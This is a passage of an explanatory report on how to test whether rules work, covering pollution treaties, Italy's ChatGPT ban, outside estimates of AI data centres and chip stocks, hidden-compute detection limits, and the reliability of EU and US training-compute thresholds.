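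This seems to overturn the earlier findings, and Isaksen offers a good explanation for part of the disagreement. If a model fits a flexible curve to a country's emissions, including the years after it ratified, the curve can follow a fall that the treaty caused. That fall is then counted as something that would have happened anyway. Isaksen repeated Aakvik and Tjøtta's approach and found that these curves were the main reason their estimate was small.

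But the whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985, and governments could not sign the protocol until July 1985. When Isaksen measured the effect from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, it was small and no longer significant. Isaksen prefers the interpretation that governments acted early because the 1979 convention had made it clear what was coming, but concedes in a footnote that countries whose emissions were already falling may instead have been more willing to ratify.

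Governments decided whether to sign after seeing how the early 1980s had gone, and those that had found the cuts easy had more reason to join. A good match for the 1970s doesn't correct for that. The 23% may therefore reflect the effect of the whole effort since 1979, or partly which governments chose to sign, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the protocol as a separate legal step.

The evidence is better for the next protocol, on nitrogen oxides, which governments adopted in 1988. Isaksen measured its effect from only a year before the meeting and found emissions 11% below those of the synthetic countries after five years and 18% below after ten. An earlier difference-in-differences study had found a roughly similar effect, about 2% a year. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result harder to dismiss. Isaksen (2020), the journal version, still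 concludes that all these protocols reduced emissions.

### Signing what you would do anyway

The suspicion about who signs predates these studies. By the mid-1990s, some political scientists and lawyers had observed that states mostly comply with treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They inferred that enforcement matters little and that help, discussion and openness work better.

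Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She goes to concerts, counts the mistakes and finds few, even where rehearsals have fallen by 75%. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and nobody makes them sign one they expect to break.

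Downs and colleagues account for difficulty by measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States comply with a shallow treaty without any threat because it requires little change. Under a deep treaty, each state could gain by cheating while the others comply, so something has to make cheating unprofitable.

They illustrate this with a model of two countries that both charge tariffs of 100%. The countries can agree to lower them, and if one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating would bring two periods of punishment. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so deeper agreements need longer punishments. Under the model's assumptions, the deepest cut that can hold is about 37%, and it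 holds only if punishment would last forever. Perfect compliance with the 5% agreement would not show whether states would keep the 37% one without the threat of punishment.

The real cases that Downs and colleagues cite mostly fit their argument. Cold War limits on nuclear missiles often matched what both sides already planned to build. The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was far more ambitious, and several of them broke it. As trade agreements became deeper, governments gave them stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude, and that some deep arms agreements around the end of the Cold War had little enforcement. They also class the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. The unreported CFC-11 production of the 2010s suggests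 that complying with the treaty later required a real sacrifice from at least some producers.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to this line of argument in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, part of a dispute over whether a legal commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund had changed their behaviour. They argued that a treaty can both screen states, by attracting those already inclined to comply, and constrain them later, when keeping their promise has become inconvenient. Evidence that willing states join therefore doesn't show that joining has no effect. They also argued that selection explained little of the difference between their critic's results and those of an earlier study by Simmons, which had found an effect.

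This reply seems logically right, and it leaves the question of how much of the change the treaty caused. If the countries that sign would have cut emissions by 25% anyway and in fact cut them by 30%, selection explains most of the fall, but the treaty still caused some of it. Downs and colleagues mainly warn about compliance rates, and that warning still holds, because a high compliance rate is compatible with an effect of any size, including zero.

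### What treaties have done in general

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined whether treaties in general achieve their aims. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, Hoffman said the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. They then pooled the 82 of higher quality. The paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found that this was true of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security. Trade and finance treaties were the only exceptions. The review raises doubts about any treaty outside those two fields that lacks an enforcement mechanism.

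The review is the broadest evidence available, and it should lower expectations of an AI treaty that consists of promises. But a review can't be better than the studies in it, and the Helsinki studies show how much a single estimate can change with the start date or the shape of a trend. If non-members copy what members do, comparing the two groups will show little effect even where the treaty changed everyone's behaviour. Researchers have also statistically evaluated only a small and probably unusual sample of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

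The finding about enforcement also doesn't prove that adding enforcement would make a failing treaty work, because trade treaties differ from human rights treaties in other ways. Exporters lose money when a foreign government breaks a trade deal, so they complain loudly, whereas a government that mistreats its own citizens may face no such pressure from abroad.

### When a rule applies to everyone

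Both designs so far need a group that the rule didn't affect. If there isn't one, the comparison has to be with the past. An interrupted time series analysis fits a trend to a long run of measurements from before the rule, extends it past the rule's start, and tests for a jump or a change of slope at that point.

Suppose a country's yearly fraud cases fall steadily from 100 to 80 over ten years. A new rule then takes effect, and five years later there are 60 cases. If the old trend of two fewer cases each year had continued, there would have been 70, so the rule's estimated effect is 10 fewer cases that year, rather than the 20 found by a simple before-and-after comparison. This assumes that the old trend would have continued without the rule and that nothing else important changed at about the same time. The scientists who noticed the unexpected CFC-11 reasoned similarly when they compared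 the measured decline with the projected one.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applied the design to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Research had already shown that many tobacco policies work where countries carry them out, but nobody had used this design to test whether adopting a treaty about them reduced smoking worldwide. Cigarette consumption was already falling when countries adopted the treaty in 2003, and the study found no significant change in the rate of the global decline. A treaty can add little even if the policies it recommends work in every country that uses them, because those countries might have adopted the policies anyway.

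A digital example is China's November 2019 rule limiting people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (David Zendle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2.4 billion user profiles. The records came from Unity, a company whose software many games run on, so the study didn't depend on what players or parents remembered.

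The researchers counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day, six days a week. If the limits had worked, heavy play should have become less common after the limits began. Instead, an account was about 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter in practice.

The results are strong evidence against a large fall in heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about children, because the records didn't show anyone's age. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and half of them stopped, the total would fall by only 5%, and a small rise among adults could hide it. Children could also have borrowed an adult's account, which is a failure of the rule, or moved to games made with other software, which the records would not show. China tightened the limits in 2021 to an hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays,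 and the results don't apply to that stricter rule.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and restored access about four weeks later. The order came suddenly and applied only in Italy while neighbouring countries carried on as before, so conditions were close to ideal for studying its effect.

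In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers' output. They collected data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. In a difference-in-differences comparison with the other countries, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

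They also built a synthetic Italy from other countries' internet use, to see whether people had got around the block. Google searches for tools that bypass censorship rose significantly in the real Italy compared with the synthetic one, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. So OpenAI complied with the order, but at least some of its users kept using the product. That would also help explain why output recovered so quickly.

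The fall of one half is somewhat uncertain because it was measured over only two working days, when anything unusual for Italian programmers could have greatly affected the result. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

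Neither analysis tests whether the ban achieved what the authority wanted, which was to protect personal data and keep children from unsuitable answers. Lines of code don't measure either of these. Researchers studied coding because GitHub publishes a daily record of it, while nobody publishes a daily count of privacy violations. Researchers can therefore report a harm that is easy to measure years before they can report a benefit, and readers may conclude there was no benefit.

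### Why rules for frontier AI are harder to test

Italy's ban affected millions of people, so there was plenty of data, but a rule for the developers of the largest models may bind only a handful of companies. To judge whether a synthetic control result could be due to chance, researchers pretend that each unaffected unit in turn was the affected one and see how often they get an equally large gap. Isaksen calculates that with one affected country, this test needs at least 41 unaffected countries to reach the usual 5% standard. The world has fewer than 41 frontier developers, and fewer still that the rules don't cover. The smaller companies that a law exempts are a poor substitute, because the reasons they are smaller probably also affect how they handle safety.

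A regulator that can't inspect every safety plan or incident report in detail could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which ones to inspect. Before inspection, the two groups would then differ only by chance, not by which companies volunteered. With only a few companies the result would still be imprecise, but each company may have dozens of products or incidents to draw from.

AI rules also tend to affect places that haven't adopted them. If a developer publishes a safety framework because of a Californian law, people everywhere can read it, and selling one version of a model everywhere would often cost less than maintaining a less safe version for other places. A comparison of California with Texas would then show no difference, even if the law had made the model safer in both. Italy's ban was easy to study partly because OpenAI could block access in a single country.

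Companies also change before a rule requires them to. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the year before SB 53 took effect. An investigator who measures the law's effect from January 2026, when it took effect, would count those frameworks as independent of the law. Some companies may have been preparing for it, and others may have acted for their own reasons. An earlier starting date would capture the preparation, but as with the Helsinki result, an investigator could not distinguish early effects from prior inclination in the data. Dated internal documents might show why a company acted, if the investigator could obtain them.

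The speed at which AI changes also makes a rule's effect harder to isolate. Isaksen could match countries on ten years of emissions before 1980, and a tonne of sulphur dioxide was the same thing throughout. ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022, and a model from then has little in common with its successors. A trend in AI incidents combines changes in what models can do, how many people use them and how carefully anyone records the harm. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, but those totals cannot show whether a rule or better engineering was responsible. Comparing short periods just before and after a sudden change avoids much of this problem, but it misses any effect that takes years to appear.

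### How much a quiet record proves

Five years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that SB 53 works, and the same problem affects any rule meant to prevent rare disasters. A short calculation shows how long the record would have to be to provide better evidence.

Suppose there are n independent occasions on which a disaster could happen, each with the same probability p. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

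(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 300 uses of a system without a disaster, the probability of one per use could still be as high as 1%. If each year counts as one occasion, it takes about 60 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 20, and about 120 to rule out 1 in 40. A law that cut the yearly risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 would be a great success, but the disaster record would not prove it within the lifetime of anyone now working on it.

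The evidence is weaker than this, because the occasions aren't independent. If the 300 uses involved only ten different models, and each model either has a dangerous flaw or doesn't, the record is closer to ten trials than to 300. The upper bound on the chance that a model has the flaw is then about 26%. (The shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small n.) If the ten developers train their models in similar ways, the record may amount to fewer than ten independent trials. The probability also doesn't stay the same, so a clean record for last year's models is weak evidence about a new one that can do things they couldn't.

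Even a very long record without a disaster would show only that the risk is low, and it might have been low without the rule. To learn whether the rule lowered it, researchers need events that are common enough to compare, such as near misses or failures that someone caught in time. If these happen 200 times a year, a fall by half is easy to see within a year or two. They are a useful proxy for disasters only if the same weaknesses cause both. Researchers also need a count that doesn't fall just because companies become less willing to report.

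## What can outsiders see of the world's AI computing power?

Computing power is harder for companies to keep private than AI incidents, whose counts depend on what companies are willing to report. A company that wants a lot of computing power must buy chips, put them in a building and connect that building to as much electricity as a city uses. Other people sell the chips, issue the building permits and supply the power, and anyone can buy a satellite image that shows the roof. Thresholds and export controls both depend on computing power, so an outside estimate of how much exists, and where, helps people check what companies and governments claim.

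### Satellite images

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat from a modern AI data centre is so bulky that most of it sits on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute finds such sites for its public database. Its researchers distinguish them from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The search usually starts from a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

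They then count the cooling units and the fans on them. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type of unit and the number and size of its fans into a cooling capacity. The next step is a short formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so confusing the two figures causes an error of about 30%.

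An image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). According to a permit document, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute.

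This agreement is unusually good. Epoch AI found a true figure for cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimate was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, the researchers compared the model's figure with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and it was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. They had also adjusted the model using the reference data, so its errors would probably be larger at a new site. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. The researchers expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which means a range of about 71 to 140 MW for a site they put at 100 MW.

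The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model can't produce an estimate for Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, because the building has no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another team would have trouble repeating its work exactly.

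### Permits and grid connections

Outsiders can estimate how much power an American data centre draws from the air quality permit it normally needs because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. Local governments often put the permit documents online, and these list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, so forty generators of 3 MW each would suggest a site that draws about 120 MW. The estimate will be too low if the operator backs up only part of the site, which Epoch AI says is increasingly common at the largest AI data centres, and too high if the company later builds less than it planned. Nobody has published a general margin of error for this method, and in many places no permits are available online.

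A company supplies the figures in its own permit application, but they are more believable than figures it might give to an AI regulator. The application goes to an air quality regulator for reasons unrelated to AI rules, and a company that leaves out some generators risks running them illegally.

A site's grid connection gives another estimate of its power use. Substations are visible from above, and their capacity limits how much power the grid can deliver. Grid operators sometimes publish large new requests for power. MISO, which serves much of the central United States, did so in 2024. But a site may use less power than its connection allows, or more if it has its own gas turbines. Records of actual consumption would be much better evidence, but utilities hold those. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that a government could get grid data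 through espionage, which isn't an option for a university or a newspaper.

These signals are most useful together. Epoch AI has six estimates of power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from sources that include direct reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. The highest is 37% above the lowest, which is close agreement for methods with such different weaknesses.

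### Chip sales and company accounts

Adding up the known sites can't give a world total, because nobody knows how many are missing from the list. The total has to come from the companies that sell the chips.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing products to investors every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data describes how the researchers use the company's comments to investors to split this revenue among chip models, then divide each model's share by its estimated price to get the number sold. Suppose Nvidia earned $10 billion in a quarter from its H100 chip. It would have sold 400,000 of them at $25,000 each, or about 312,000 at $32,000 each, which are the low and high ends of the researchers' price range for 2024. The price is probably the weakest part of the calculation because buyers negotiate in private.

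The model's estimates can be checked against sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive gave in late 2025. He said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, not counting China. The model had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. Its combined total was only 2% too low, so the researchers may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

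The estimates for other makers rest on weaker evidence. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own AI chips it buys, so the researchers estimate the number from what its supplier Broadcom tells investors and from a model of production costs. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon figures.

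Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's cumulative total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the different chips' combined performance.

### From megawatts to FLOP

AI rules usually count operations, so an estimate in megawatts needs converting. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and network around it. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 71,000 of them.

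Each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP a second in a 16-bit number format. (In 8-bit formats, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use, it can do about twice as many.) Chips don't reach their maximum speed in training, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another, so assume they average 40% of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the site performs

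71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about twice the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

If only the number of days changes, the site would perform 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, which is below the threshold. It would cross the threshold after about 41 days and reach 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the 90-day result would be between 1.6 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold either way. For this site, then, the imprecision of the satellite estimate matters less than the length of the training run, which satellites cannot measure.

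Computing power also depends on the type of chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, the known AI data centre with the highest power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 946 MW but has 36% more computing power, because its chips do more computation per watt. Chips aren't visible from above, so Epoch AI's researchers usually infer the type from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying at the time.

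Such a calculation gives an upper limit on the computing a site could have done in that period, but it does not show that anyone trained a model there. The chips could have spent the 90 days answering users' questions or running thousands of small experiments, and the fans on the roof would look the same. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

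Outsiders often don't know who is using the chips either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 MW and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, and names Google DeepMind as its user, but labels this "speculative". Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and the arrangements for a given site are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore treats the computing power a developer uses separately from what it owns. The upper limit also applies to a site, not a model, because a developer can train one model across several sites.

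### Chips made, minus chips found

Researchers can check the sales data and the site data against each other, much as scientists used air samples to check reports of CFC production. Subtracting the number of chips researchers have located from the number companies have made shows how many are unaccounted for.

Epoch AI does a version of this to measure its own coverage. It estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That range implies that 21% to 70% of the total was at sites not in the database.

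Most of the computing power missing from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database may not be secret. The database mainly covers American sites that opened in 2024 or later and prioritises large ones, so many data centres below 100 MW are missing. Its coverage of other countries is growing, and it lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China. According to Epoch AI, some chips are also awaiting installation, others have broken or gone out of use, and smugglers have taken some to China.

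The untraced remainder is smaller if the aim is to find each chip's owner instead of its building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use earlier data from Epoch AI, which identified the company that owned 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

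The missing million chips are only 5% of the estimated world total, and the estimate for a whole generation of Nvidia chips was off by 15%. A 5% error in the world total could mean that no chips are missing or that two million are. The subtraction might reveal a very large diversion, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be half a percent of the total, far too little to detect this way.

Uncertainty about when chips wear out adds relatively little error to estimates of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes a wide range of lifespans, about three to six years, but most chips were sold too recently to have worn out. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing grew from $11.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year.

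### How far the comparison with air goes

Scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions because the gas spread through the air and broke down slowly, they could sample it without permission, and governments had reported making almost none. Computing power meets only some of these conditions.

Outsiders have to find data centres one at a time, because the heat from each disperses within a short distance. There is no equivalent of the Mauna Loa Observatory, where one instrument can pick up activity thousands of kilometres away. Outsiders also can't tell from the sites they have found how much computing power they have missed. A training run leaves nothing for them to see once it ends, but the buildings remain, and researchers can use old satellite images to work out years later when construction began.

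Chips should be easier to track than gases in one respect, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that three firms make the special memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In principle, the records of a few companies could give a world total for chips, as air measurements did for gases.

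Companies can refuse to share their records, or change them. How independent their figures are also depends on the rule. SB 53 applies to model developers, so Nvidia's sales figures are outside evidence about those developers. Export controls apply to Nvidia itself, so the same figures are self-reported when used to judge whether those controls work.

The biggest difference may be that no treaty requires countries to declare where their AI chips are, so a million chips in unknown locations don't contradict anyone's report. If a treaty did require declarations, inspectors could compare each one with satellite images and sales records, and a large undeclared site would be a clear breach.

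Researchers can still compare two estimates of their own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that China has obtained through every channel, then estimates how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models. The second method resembles a top-down estimate, but it relies on assumptions about how efficiently Chinese developers use their chips rather than on a direct measurement such as an air sample.

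### How large could a hidden data centre be?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre that nobody is trying to hide probably becomes noticeable at around 10 MW. They equate this with 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming about one kilowatt each.

Outsiders would probably recognise an AI data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. An array of towers beside such a small building looks odd, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW facility can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A 0.1 MW facility, enough for about 100 chips, fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

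The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one open-source test in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between about 3 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A search for secret data centres also has to avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings, ten of which are secret data centres, and a classifier flags all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would have about 10,000 buildings to visit. They could narrow the list with electricity records, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most buildings don't. But some cold stores and factories also draw steady power, as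 do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has counted 137. And a site that generated its own power wouldn't appear in a utility's records.

Researchers disagree more about deliberately hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues were optimistic in 2024 about infrared images, because the heat from computing hardware is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart also thought infrared could work, since a running data centre may stay at a steady temperature all day. But they warned that ordinary images may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, and they added methods for detecting underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten are the most cautious. They think nobody could confidently rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Their rough upper limit is the million or so chips they expect to remain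 unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered how much AI computing power China could divert in a slightly different case, where governments agree to slow AI down. A reader quotes its estimate in the comments on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides were competent, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. The scenario's own median is higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, because it assumes a much larger world stock by then.

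The two estimates measure different things, though they look compatible. One is the size of a single building that might go unnoticed, and the other is a country's whole secret stock, which could be spread across many buildings. The AI Futures Project also requires proof, not just suspicion, which makes a larger stock possible. Its members had different intuitions about secret projects and say they remain very uncertain.

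A site at the edge of what satellites can detect could cross SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in under a year. With the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 290 days, and 100,000 would reach it in about 29.

A developer could also spread the chips across many sites. A hundred 1 MW sites have the same total power as the 100 MW site above, and each would look from outside like a building with ordinary air conditioning. But the chips would have to exchange data over much slower connections, which makes training less efficient, and a hundred sites would involve more landlords and staff who could reveal the project. Suppliers might notice too, since Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. However, they also warn that if training ever works well across thousands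 of consumer devices, even checks on AI chips would miss it.

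## Do compute thresholds catch the models they are meant to catch?

An estimate of training compute has legal consequences only where a law sets a threshold for extra duties. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and newer laws in New York and Illinois set it ten times higher, at 10^26. The American laws also have conditions on a developer's revenue or costs. In California, the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue.

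The US federal government no longer has such a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed could do 10^26 operations in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) thinks, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that the order at least showed that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

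Binding rules for model developers are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places without a frontier developer. Of these, only the EU legally obliges developers to evaluate their models.

The EU uses its compute threshold as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), available online from the marketing news site PPC Land (2025), set out the details. The Commission presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against cyberattack,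 and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it can't avoid these duties by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it thinks the model is equally capable or influential.

A threshold can fail in several ways. The developer's FLOP figure may be wrong. The figure may be right, but the threshold may still pick out the wrong models. Or the threshold may pick out the right models, but the duties it triggers may not make anyone safer.

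### Two ways to count the operations

The quickest method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is roughly six per parameter per token.

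Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one. The formula works for large models that use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the analyst should count only the active ones.

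The other method starts from the hardware, as in the earlier calculation for a 100 MW data centre:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s would take about 26 million chip-hours at the 40% utilisation assumed for that data centre, and about 30 million at 35%.

The two methods need different records, so an investigator with both sets can check one against the other. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list this cross-check as one possible way to verify a declared training run.

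Neither formula specifies which computing to count. The Commission wants developers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, or research experiments that produce only knowledge for its staff.

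### Can anyone check the developer's figure?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. That can be before training begins. In the notice, the developer gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and describes how it calculated the estimate.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it means that little can be concluded from which side of the threshold a borderline model falls on.

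The notice goes to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets, so the public has to rely on what developers choose to publish. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate training compute from outside the companies. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and graded its confidence in each estimate. It rated only nine of the estimates high-precision, and none of those was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For most of the nine, including models from Meta, Nvidia and Huawei, it could use the parameter count and the amount of data. For xAI's Grok models it used training time, the available chips and public statements, and for Inflection-2 it used the compute figure in the developer's own announcement.

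Even the best of these estimates aren't fully independent. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are free to download, but the researchers can't tell from the weights how many tokens it was trained on, so they have to take the developer's word for it.

When a developer publishes neither number, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. Its researchers use models with known training compute to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, then find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. They checked the method by hiding the true figures for known models and trying to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

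That is a large error for a model near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU line, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. One of Meta's Llama 3 models used 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. The American line of 10^26 FLOP has the same problem. Epoch AI thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of that line.

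Disclosure doesn't seem to have improved since. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although xAI had released the model a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued, the largest run by then should have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth slowed or the largest runs are no longer public, and it's hard for outsiders to tell which.

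For now, outside estimates can expose a reported compute figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, and perhaps one wrong by a factor of five, but they can't show that a developer who reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP really used 1.5 × 10^25.

### How many models are above the line?

Besides the 33 models it counted as above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found 22 that it believed were below that level but couldn't be sure about. It had searched recent releases, test leaderboards and popular downloads, so a model that nobody had announced would not appear.

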